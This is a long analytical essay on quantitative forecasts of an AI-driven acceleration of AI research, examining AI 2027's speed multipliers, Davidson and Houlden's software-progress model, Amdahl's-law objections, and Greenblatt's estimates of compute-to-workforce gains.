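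The SAR by definition covers the expertise of top researchers with complementary skills, so the penalty is for shared errors of judgement, not missing knowledge. The forecast uses a much smaller penalty for coding, presumably because tests expose many coding mistakes. A company could reduce the penalty by training several different models, though each would get less compute.

### Two other routes to the multiplier

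Kokotajlo and Lifland also used interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast as a human, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. One researcher expected three years of ordinary progress to take two years (1.5 times the normal pace), and another expected 60 years of progress to take three (20 times). The other three gave answers in between, mostly from 3 to 10 times.

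Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the answers as a median of about 5. They double it because about half of ordinary AI progress comes from growing compute, which the copies wouldn't speed up. Software would therefore have to improve about twice as fast to produce the same overall speedup. They then multiply by 2.5 because the interviewees imagined copies of all their colleagues, whereas the SAR is as good as the best researchers. The result is 24, with a 90% range from 5 to 112.

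The estimates of 24 and 26 are not fully independent, because both use the 2.5 from the survey of eight people, though the forecasters take some comfort from how close they are. Only the estimate of 26 includes a penalty for lost diversity. The interviewees' imaginary company had copies of everyone and so kept its diversity, but a company that ran only copies of its best researcher would lose it. Applying the same penalty to the interview estimate would halve it to about 12. The sample is also small, and Forethought, which found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks, considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

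A third calculation gave a multiplier of 417. It adds factors for better experiment design, smaller experiments and flexible use of compute to the list used for the superhuman coder. The largest new factors are for research taste, with 2 to 8 from the amount of thought and 1.5 to 5 from its quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the result aside because it "feels too high".

The interviews provide a better reason to distrust it. When the same five people estimated individual sources of speed, such as experiments without bugs, the product of their answers averaged about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of overall progress. Multiplying the gains overstates the total because they overlap. For example, a researcher with the judgement to skip a useless experiment can't also save time by stopping it early. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 may also be too high, because it comes from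 the same kind of list. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the problem.

### Beyond the best human researcher

No people perform above the SAR's level, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from a difference they found among humans. Their eight respondents estimated that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best employee's research taste instead of the median employee's, leaving engineering skill aside. The SIAR is defined as two such gaps above the SAR, so its multiplier is the SAR's 25 times 3.25 squared (about 10), or roughly 250.

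Squaring also magnifies any error in the survey. The SIAR's multiplier would be 100 if the true gap in taste were 2, and 625 if it were 5.

The multiplier for ASI depends on a guess about how far ASI is beyond SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that exceeding the best of the whole field, rather than of one company, takes a little less than another SAR-to-SIAR jump. They add about half a jump for becoming equally good at every other cognitive task, for a total of about 1.25 jumps. That would multiply progress by 10^1.25, or about 18, but they reduce this to 8 because they expect diminishing returns. This raises the multiplier from 250 at SIAR to 2,000 at ASI.

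These numbers require research taste to go far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it can, and that the best possible choice of experiments would be worth at least 1,000 times as much as the best human's. The rise from 25 to 2,000 would use a factor of 80 of that. Their main evidence is that the best researchers seem much better than good ones. The median researcher at a frontier company is perhaps 3 to 10 times better than the median AI researcher worldwide, and the best are about three times better than that. If humans were close to a ceiling, the best researchers should be closer together in ability.

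The forecasters suggest that a thousand or a million Earths would probably produce someone with about ten times better taste than anyone alive, which is roughly the level of the SIAR. AI systems could go further, because their designers can change things that human biology keeps fixed, such as brain size and the way the brain learns. They call this reasoning highly speculative.

A rough calculation shows that the claim about extra Earths depends on how a company chose its staff. Suppose that research taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which people differ by multiples and a few are exceptional, and that the best of a company's 1,000 researchers has 3.25 times the taste of the median. That survey result is compatible with either of two assumptions about the staff. If they are the 1,000 most able of eight billion people, the best person on a million Earths would be about eight times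 as good as the best today, which is close to the forecasters' guess. If they are a random sample of a larger pool of researchers, the best of a billion people from that pool would be only about three times as good as the company's best.

One researcher whom Forethought interviewed argued that noise in experimental data limits how good anyone, however intelligent, can be at choosing experiments. If the available evidence favours two ideas equally, better judgement can't reveal which one will work. Another interviewee thought that a small share of experiments produces most of the value, which would leave much more to gain from choosing well.

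The lack of a visible ceiling among humans is therefore decent evidence that AI can become somewhat better than the best researcher, but much weaker evidence for a factor of 80. Some of the apparent gap between researchers may also be luck, because people identify the best researchers partly by whose ideas happened to succeed.

### From decades to months

The human-only years are even harder to estimate than the multipliers. For the step from superhuman coder to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider several cases:

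- There is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR, so the step takes no time.
- There is a 25% chance that the AI only needs new training environments that are no more expensive to run, which people could build in about two years.
- There is a 30% chance that the new training would need more compute than the company has. People would then have to make training more efficient, which might take five years.
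- There is a 30% chance that the AI has a deeper scientific limitation, such as needing too much data to learn. This might also take about five years.

They summarise the cases other than the first as a median of four years.

For the step from SAR to SIAR, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that each doubling of total research effort multiplies the AI's research ability by the same amount. It estimates that the field will have put in about ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches a median OpenBrain researcher, and that reaching the SAR would take another five human-only years. Total effort would then have grown by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15 years. Measured in multiples of ability, the gap between the SAR and the SIAR is twice the gap between the median researcher and the SAR. Effort must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 to about 34 years, which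 adds 19 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the earlier gap took five years. If it took one year, the next would take 2.3 years, and if it took 25, the next would take about 390. The central estimate implies an r of about 4, which is higher than the 1.2 Tom Davidson estimated at about the same time because Kokotajlo and Lifland give more weight to qualitative jumps in ability. A similar calculation for the step from SIAR to ASI gives a median of 95 years.

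To convert these times, the forecasters let the multiplier rise exponentially during each step. If people alone would need H years and the multiplier rises from A to B, the calendar time is:

T = H × (1/A − 1/B) / ln(B/A)

For the step from SAR to SIAR, H is 19 years, A is 25 and B is 250, so T is 0.3 years. The average multiplier over the step is 64.

| Step | Human-only years (80% range) | Average multiplier | Median calendar time |
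|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 10 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 64 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 590 | 0.16 years |

The step that would take humans the longest takes the least calendar time because, at least in the median estimates, the multiplier grows by a larger factor at each milestone than the work needed to reach the next one does.

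| Milestone | Median date in the forecast | 80% range | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

All these dates depend on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. The forecast gives an upper limit of 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR, but this looks like a misprint for 5.6. The 380 human-only years would take about six years at an average multiplier of 64, which also fits the range of dates.

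The ranges are wide, but they leave out important uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation varies the human-only years but keeps the multipliers fixed, even though the multiplier for the SAR has its own 90% range of 8 to 139. If the SIAR is still ten times as productive as the SAR, the 19-year step takes about 11 months with a SAR multiplier of 8 and less than three weeks with a multiplier of 139.

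Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for estimates. Four gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to SAR. Three gave a median of one year for the step from SAR to SIAR, though they expected humans to need only 11.5 years instead of 19. They must have expected much smaller multipliers, averaging about 12 if the two medians are comparable.

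Lifland later told AXRP that the human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. Nobody has observed a company with a superhuman coder trying to improve it using only human labor.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole process can go. For a process to run 2,000 times faster, at most 0.05% of the original work, or about one hour in a working year, can stay at its old speed.

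Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law limits how quickly a company can do its current tasks, but the company could choose better tasks. For example, an AI might be brilliant at selecting experiments but no help in carrying them out. If researchers learn ten times as much from each experiment as before, progress can be ten times as fast even if experiments take just as long. That is more than the factor of two that Amdahl's law seems to allow if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time.

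The software engineer Steve Newman found this unconvincing. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he argued that AI research consists of many different activities, including collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that excellence at one doesn't always make up for slowness at another. He imagined 200 activities, including ten that AI hardly helps with. If each of the ten is at least 0.1% of the work, together they make up at least 1%, and progress can't go more than 100 times as fast. Newman also expected AI to develop good judgement about experiments late, so this judgement couldn't make up for other weaknesses early in takeoff.

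Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that the milestones rule out this situation by definition. An AI that is poor at ten necessary activities isn't yet a SAR. Once it matches the best people at all ten and does them 30 times as fast, the limit in Newman's example rises from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt thought any remaining objection had to be about compute for experiments. He considered AI 2027's multipliers too high and its human-only times somewhat too long.

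In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted the point about definitions and withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But he said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because they demand more than he had thought. He still doubted that AI would improve quickly at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and he wanted a full list of what goes into building a new model. Lifland had told him that the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers do to improve AI's research ability, but that data collection probably belongs in a separate category. Data collection could therefore still hold back progress after the SAR arrives if AI can't speed it up.

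Greenblatt's reply answers the objection for the milestones but not for the time between them. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise smoothly during each step. If one bottleneck activity held the multiplier at its starting value until the end of each step, going from superhuman coder to SAR would take 0.8 years in the four-year case, and the two later steps would take 0.76 and 0.38 years. On the central estimates, takeoff would then last almost two years instead of a little under one. That delay is substantial, but much smaller than the effect of a few more decades of human-only work or a multiplier of 8 instead of 25.

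An AI that is better than people at every activity may still have to wait for experiments to finish. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, calls a rise to 100 times normal speed very unlikely and points out that the figure covers the time needed to train models as well as to write code. Kokotajlo and Lifland include some of this waiting in their factor of 7, but their estimates for AIs beyond the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depend on better research taste getting more and more out of the same chips.

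In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which combines timelines and takeoff in a single simulation. In this model, research taste is the main driver of the fastest takeoffs.

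## Davidson and Houlden's model: everything converted into extra copies

Kokotajlo and Lifland give speed, numbers and ability separate multipliers. Davidson and Houlden measure all three in a single unit, the number of parallel copies that would be equally useful. They simulate how that number grows after a company deploys ASARA, assuming the company's compute stays fixed and nobody slows the work down to understand it, make it safe or assess the legal risks. The simulation is four lines of code, so the results depend almost entirely on the inputs.

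### The equations

The model is the growth law with compute for experiments added. Leaving out constants, it reads:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = S

Research input, R, combines cognitive labour, L, with experiment compute, C. The exponent on labour, α, is the share of software progress attributed to labour, which Davidson and Houlden put at one half. Doubling labour while compute stays fixed therefore multiplies research input by 2^0.5, a 41% increase. Every further doubling of labour adds another 41%, however scarce compute becomes relative to labour. Some other formulas would cap the total gain from adding labour.

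Because C is constant, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λα−β), and each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities that are easier to estimate, p = λα and r = λα/β:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to software R&D, reduced to allow for fixed compute. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and p determines how sharply it speeds up or slows down. For example, if r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes about 12% less time than the last, and the pace of progress doubles after five or six doublings.

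The model sets a ceiling on how good software can get and lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. This keeps software from becoming infinitely good in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden say the rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before the ceiling because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

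The simulation runs many times, each time with four inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r when ASARA arrives | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The other inputs follow log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. About 58% of the draws for r are above 1. r and p are drawn independently even though both contain λα, because the historical evidence is about r itself. A high p with the same r implies a high β.

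### The initial speed-up

ASARA provides 30 copies per human researcher, each of average ability for the company and thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which raises cognitive labour 900-fold. If Davidson and Houlden had chosen a weaker AI that raised labour only tenfold, the early stage would have been so slow that growth in compute, which they leave out, would have mattered a great deal. If they had chosen a stronger AI that raised labour 100,000-fold, much of the explosion would have been over before the simulation began.

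To estimate how much ASARA speeds up software progress, they apply λ, which they set at 0.6, to the number of copies but not to thinking speed. Labour's share, α, applies to both:

- Thirty times as many copies multiply progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3 = 2.8.
- Thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5 = 5.5.
- Together they multiply it by about 15.

The λ penalty applies to copies because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. A single faster researcher avoids both problems but gets no extra chips, which the exponent α accounts for.

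The result therefore depends on how the company divides its compute between more copies and faster ones. For the same total amount of thinking, a thousand copies per researcher at human speed would make progress 7.9 times as fast, while ten copies per researcher at 100 times human speed would make it 20 times as fast.

After this first jump, the simulation converts every improvement, including faster thinking, into an equivalent number of extra copies. Doubling thinking speed multiplies progress by 2^0.5. Achieving the same gain with copies alone would take 3.2 times as many, so the simulation counts a doubling of speed as about 1.7 doublings of software.

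Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for their λ value of 0.6. They refer readers to the "parallelization penalty" in Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, which users can vary on the website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a discussion of that model under *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, one participant pointed out that the penalty's name suggests it covers only concurrent work, but the mathematics seems to cover more. If so, a value chosen for the older model may be wrong for copies alone. The initial speed-up would be about 11 with λ at 0.4, which is about the harshest value Greenblatt has heard of, and 25 with λ at 0.9.

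The other estimates that Davidson and Houlden consider are also mostly above 8. In Forethought's interviews, the researchers' overall answers imply a software speed-up of 10, while multiplying their answers about separate sources of speed gives 28. AI 2027's multipliers of 7 for speed and 3 for numbers give 21. But its figure for the superhuman coder, which may be about as capable as ASARA, is only 5.

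Davidson and Houlden still centre their range on 8, partly out of caution and partly because they expect weaker AI systems to have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives, leaving less for it to gain. The second reason is a sensible one for going below 15, but it doesn't determine how far below. The simulated explosion speeds up in proportion to this number, so with 15 instead of 8, every stage would take a little over half as long.

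### How better ability becomes extra copies

When each copy of a model needs less compute to run, the same hardware can run more copies. To count an improvement that makes the model more capable, Davidson and Houlden need to decide how many extra copies would be equivalent to the gain in ability.

If researchers double training efficiency, the same chips can train a model as if there were twice as many of them. The new model is more capable, so each unit of compute spent running it produces more useful research. It also takes about 1.4 times less compute to run than a model trained with the old methods and twice as much compute. The factor is 1.4 because developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together, so a method that reaches the same performance with a model 1.4 times smaller also needs 1.4 times less data, which halves the training compute.

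Davidson and Houlden estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth 2 doublings of parallel labour in total. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5, giving more weight to the experiments. Cheaper running accounts for half a doubling of copies. The remaining 1.5 doublings come from the gain in ability, which is therefore worth three times as much as the saving in running costs.

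The exchange rate also determines how fast software has been improving in the model's units. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because each doubling counts as two under the exchange rate.

### How r gets from 1.4 to 1.2

The estimate of r starts from the 1.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments:

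| Consideration | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | Starting value | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also produce more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
| Hardware stays at the same scale | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

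Improvements after the main training run include fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, came from this kind of work.

Davidson and Houlden reduce the figure from 4 to 3 to account for the growing supply of experiment compute that helped past researchers. They keep the reduction small because the most useful experiments are probably close in size to the largest training runs, which grew along with the supply of compute.

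The adjustment for hardware scale is larger. Each time researchers got much bigger computers, they could look for methods that work only at the new size, including easy ones that nobody had found yet. A company with fixed hardware can't do this. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden use *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which tracks the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, on a standard set of images. This fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for image recognition, which includes progress at larger scales, is nine months, which gives the factor of 9/16. The correction may be slightly too strong, because the hardware needed to match AlexNet shrank over the period instead of staying fixed.

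The final subtraction follows from the ceiling on software improvement. If software is about ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) from its limits and r falls steadily to zero on the way, each tenfold improvement lowers r by 0.17. Davidson and Houlden expect about three such improvements by 2030, which would lower r by 0.5. If ASARA arrived after only one, r would still be about 1.5.

The final value of r is close to the starting value only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, and changing any of them can move r across the threshold. If one doubling of training efficiency were worth 1.7 doublings of labour, as in the machine-learning experiments, r would be almost exactly 1. If it were worth 2.5, as in the productivity studies, r would be 1.5. Without the adjustment for hardware scale, r would be about 2.1.

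Davidson and Houlden also estimate r without counting any gain in ability. They lower 1.4 to about 1, because the compute needed to run a model falls more slowly than the compute needed to train one. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that let a finished model run on less compute, such as storing its weights with less precision. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table. If those apply equally to the compute needed to run models, they would reduce r to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how many extra copies a gain in ability is assumed to equal.

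*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes the broader criticism that estimates of r rest on weak data and models of the wrong form. It reviews earlier estimates and still finds a substantial probability that r is above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and it recommends targeted experiments to settle the question.

### How far software can improve

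Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the ceiling in two stages, with human learning as the intermediate point. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning take about 10^24 operations. They suppose that training ASARA takes 10^28 operations, so ASARA learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they put this gap at 2 to 6 OOMs.

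Human learning could itself be far more efficient, and they guess how much each possible improvement would be worth:

| Improvement on human learning | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a system as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Going beyond the natural variation between people | 3 to 10 |
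| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The most valuable item is the amount of data. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, but a person who takes in one piece of data a second gets only about 10^9 in thirty years. The Chinchilla scaling rule, from a 2022 DeepMind paper, suggests that training uses compute most efficiently with about 20 tokens for each of a model's parameters (the learned numbers in the network). If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller system trained on more data could match a brain's performance with 4 to 5 OOMs less training compute. The brain may follow quite different rules, but people certainly don't live long enough to take in thousands of years of data.

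Together, the gains multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper end to 10, because 14 seems extremely high and some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between ASARA and human learning gives 6 to 16 OOMs. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

Davidson and Houlden then convert years into doublings by assuming that effective compute has doubled four times a year. This is a small inconsistency, because four doublings make sixteenfold growth and their own estimate is tenfold. As a result, the simulated ceiling is about 20% more doublings away than their estimate implies.

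The guesses themselves are a much bigger problem. One reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth at most 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that he had asked various people to guess and had others review the answers. He agreed that this item was especially poorly grounded and the true uncertainty was wider than the simulated range. The history of AI is not much help either. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 improved by about 2 OOMs in three years, and found no clear examples of much larger gains. But that measures the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas the ceiling concerns how much ability a fixed amount of compute can produce. Davidson accepted that this weakens the historical case against a distant ceiling.

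### A run with the median values

With the median inputs, the first doubling takes an eighth of three months, or 11.4 days. Software has accounted for half of recent progress, so a year of ordinary AI progress equals eight software doublings, four from software and the equivalent of four from compute. A ceiling 11 years of ordinary progress away is therefore 88 doublings away, and r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling.

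The first step multiplies the doubling time by 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 2^(−0.05) = 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11 days. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Doubling | r | Length in days | Days since ASARA at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 43 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 153 |
| 24th | 0.89 | 9.4 | 224 |
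| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 | 357 |

Progress accelerates by only a third over about five months, then slows down. Three years of ordinary progress, or 24 doublings, take a little over seven months, and the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. Most of this gain comes from the initial eightfold jump. With these inputs, the feedback loop mainly keeps the pace from falling for most of the year.

Two large effects nearly cancel throughout the run. By the start of the 35th doubling, growth in labour has sped up progress by a factor of about 1,200, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements has slowed it by a factor of about 1,600. A small error in either exponent would greatly change the outcome.

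### Results

Across all the random draws, Davidson and Houlden find:

| Progress at recent overall rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise readers to trust at most one significant figure, so their main results are about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten. A year of progress here includes the usual contribution from compute, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to equal three years of overall progress.

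The 60% is easy to reproduce. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, that speed-up would have to be at least 6, which it is in about 60% of draws. Ten years of progress in one year is less likely because it requires the ceiling to be more than ten years away, which has a 60% chance, and r to start above 1, which has a 58% chance. Both conditions hold in about 35% of draws. A reader who kept r constant until software reached the ceiling got 33%. The gradual fall in r accounts for most of the remaining drop to 18%, because many runs slow down well before they reach ten years of progress.

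Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. This follows from the ceiling, which leaves room for no more than 16 years of progress in any draw. The result for three years is more secure. When Davidson raised the upper limit on gains beyond human learning from 10 OOMs to 16, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of fifteen years of progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

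Davidson and Houlden describe the AI at the end of such a run using Greenblatt's estimate of how software gains divide between the number of copies, thinking speed and ability. They also use the estimate for a rough comparison with AI 2027, whose median forecast they interpret as about six years of progress in eight months. They think there is about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that forecast.

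Compute would probably keep growing in reality. Davidson roughly estimates that this would add between half a year and a year to the progress made in the first year.

### Two variants

**Retraining.** Many software improvements take effect only when the company trains a new model. At the median starting pace, software doubles almost nine times in the three months that a large training run takes now. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. For later stages, they assume that each time the pace of progress doubles, the company must halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one software doubling. A doubling of the pace that would otherwise take five software doublings therefore takes six.

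This makes almost no difference. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% in the matching run without it. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises slightly, from 17% to 19%, because the adjustment also makes the slowdown gentler. When progress slows, the company can go back to longer training runs.

The main simulation begins with a sudden jump when ASARA arrives. In a variant with a gradual start, AI initially speeds up software progress by only 10%, and the boost grows over five years to its full value, a factor of between 2 and 32, while compute grows about 4,000-fold. Because this variant starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 and move the ceiling three years further away.

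In the variant with a gradual start, the chance of three years of progress in one rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson attributed the increases to the variant's higher r and more distant ceiling, and said that a gradual start would slow takeoff if the other inputs were unchanged. This is further evidence that the ten-year result is sensitive to r and the ceiling.

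### Can any number of people equal a superhuman researcher?

One reader raised a more basic objection to converting ability into copies. They pointed out that the data on r describe human researchers, and that nobody has data on researchers far beyond the human range. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI might make discoveries in a month that no number of people could make in the same time. The reader imagined a person who had memorised and understood the entire internet. This person would approach research from a direction nobody had tried and find easy discoveries that everyone else had missed, so the past difficulty of finding ideas would be a poor guide to what they could do in the first year.

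Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from greater ability, especially since the company would already have more copies than it could use well. He defended the model by saying that people need only estimate the value of a small improvement in ability, which they can do from differences between existing researchers. They never have to compare a genius directly with a crowd.

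In Davidson's illustration, researchers one standard deviation more productive than average are worth three times as many average researchers, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5, researchers almost six standard deviations above average make progress ten times as fast. The model would treat this as about 500 times as many copies. Davidson accepted that in reality a tenfold speed-up might be impossible with any number of average researchers. The model unrealistically assumes that ability is interchangeable with copies and that extra copies keep helping without limit, and he hoped that these two errors would roughly cancel out.

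This is a good answer to the objection as stated. The 35 doublings in the median run would mean 34 billion times as many copies, which is absurd if it counts workers but not if it records 35 equal steps in usefulness. The answer works only if the steps are equal, though. If each standard deviation makes progress 1.5 times as fast, ten make it 58 times as fast. With a factor of 1.4, progress would be 29 times as fast, and with 1.6, about 110 times.

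It also depends on Davidson and Houlden's assumption that each doubling of effective compute will continue to improve AI as much as it has in recent years. That may fail if the company runs short of good training data. Another reader noted that much recent progress came from using the stock of text already on the internet, which extra researchers can't enlarge. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but he expected automated researchers to make their own training material, which might suit the skills they need better than internet text does.

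The gains from each step up in ability could also grow. The reader's argument implies that an AI more capable than anyone before it could make a whole set of discoveries that no one else could. Davidson thought one could test this by comparing the best human researchers with those just below them. If the gap in output between the tenth-best researcher and the best is as large as the gap between a median researcher and a top one, then a given increase in ability is worth more at the top.

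The size of the steps within the human range is uncertain too. The median inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research about four times as fast. Davidson checked this against AI 2027's survey of researchers and Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones, and got only 2.2 times. He noted that the figure might be higher if all the gain went into ability, because Greenblatt assumes some of it goes into numbers and speed. But if 2.2 were right, a doubling of training efficiency would be worth only 1.1 doublings of copies instead of 2, and r would start at about 0.7. ASARA would still bring the initial jump in speed, but each later doubling would take at least 9% longer than the one before.

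## Greenblatt's estimate: what a tenfold software gain buys

Davidson and Houlden convert greater ability into extra copies, whereas Greenblatt starts with a software gain and estimates the workforce it would produce. He published the estimate in June 2025 in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, and called it more speculative than most of his writing.

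Greenblatt measures software gains in effective compute, the training compute that older methods would need for the same result. His median guess is that a company going as fast as possible would gain a factor of a million (six OOMs) in the first year after fully automating its AI research. That is about five years of progress at recent rates. He counts the research as fully automated if the company could remove all but five or ten people from it and, after a short adjustment, lose less than 5% of its speed.

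### From a million workers to billions

Greenblatt guesses that at full automation the company could run 20,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person and roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. After some time to adapt, each would be about as good as the hundredth-best person in similar professions. The speed is the same as AutomatedCorp's. He multiplies 5 for direct speed, 3 for working around the clock, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the computation spent on each step or passing work to a cheaper, faster model, then rounds the result from 60 down to 50. Because it includes all these factors, the figure is closer to task-completion speed than to thinking speed.

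Each further order of magnitude then brings three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. An engineer who goes from 1,000th best to 100th best, for example, has made a tenfold improvement. Greenblatt offers this as one split that a company could plausibly achieve, without arguing that it is the best one.

| OOMs gained | Copies | Speed relative to a human | Worker-equivalents |
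|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million |
| 1 | 60,000 | 63 | 3.75 million |
| 2 | 180,000 | 78 | 14 million |
| 3 | 540,000 | 98 | 53 million |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 122 | 198 million |
| 5 | 4.9 million | 153 | 742 million |
| 6 | 14.6 million | 191 | 2.8 billion |

Greenblatt rounds the growth in copies from 3^6 = 729 up to 1,000 and the growth in speed from 1.25^6 = 3.8 up to 4. This gives 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, or 4 billion worker-equivalents, before counting any gain in ability. Davidson and Houlden apply the same rounded split to their own starting workforce and get 30 million researchers at 120 times human speed.

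### Exchanging slow workers for fast ones

The number of worker-equivalents is the number of copies multiplied by their speed. Greenblatt suggests picturing the first workforce as a million researchers, any fifty of whom can merge into one person who thinks fifty times as fast. After a gain of six orders of magnitude, 200 can merge into one.

This one-for-one rule is a fair way to count work, but it overstates what chips can do. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave a less favourable rate in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), where a company can replace k³ copies with one copy that is k² times as fast. If k is 5, the company replaces 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast, so total output falls by a factor of five.

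The rate comes from the way chips share a matrix multiplication. Splitting the work in two along each of its three dimensions takes eight times as many chips and doubles the total communication and memory traffic. Each chip then spends half as much of its time calculating, so the model runs only four times as fast. In general, running a model s times as fast should raise the cost per token by a factor of the square root of s.

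| Speed-up | Cost per token under Steinhardt's rule | Price or projected cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode) | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 8 times (GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast) | 2.8 times | 6 times |
| 30 times (AI 2027's projection) | 5.5 times | 15 times |

In practice, running a model faster seems to cost more than the rule implies, and the gap widens at higher speeds. But prices are only a loose guide to cost. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic cut the price of fast mode from six times its standard rate to twice that rate, for the same 2.5-fold gain in speed.

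The time that chips spend synchronising also sets a maximum speed that no price can overcome on a given type of chip. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives it from a simple model of the time needed to generate one token on N chips:

time per token = a × (√N − 1) + b/N

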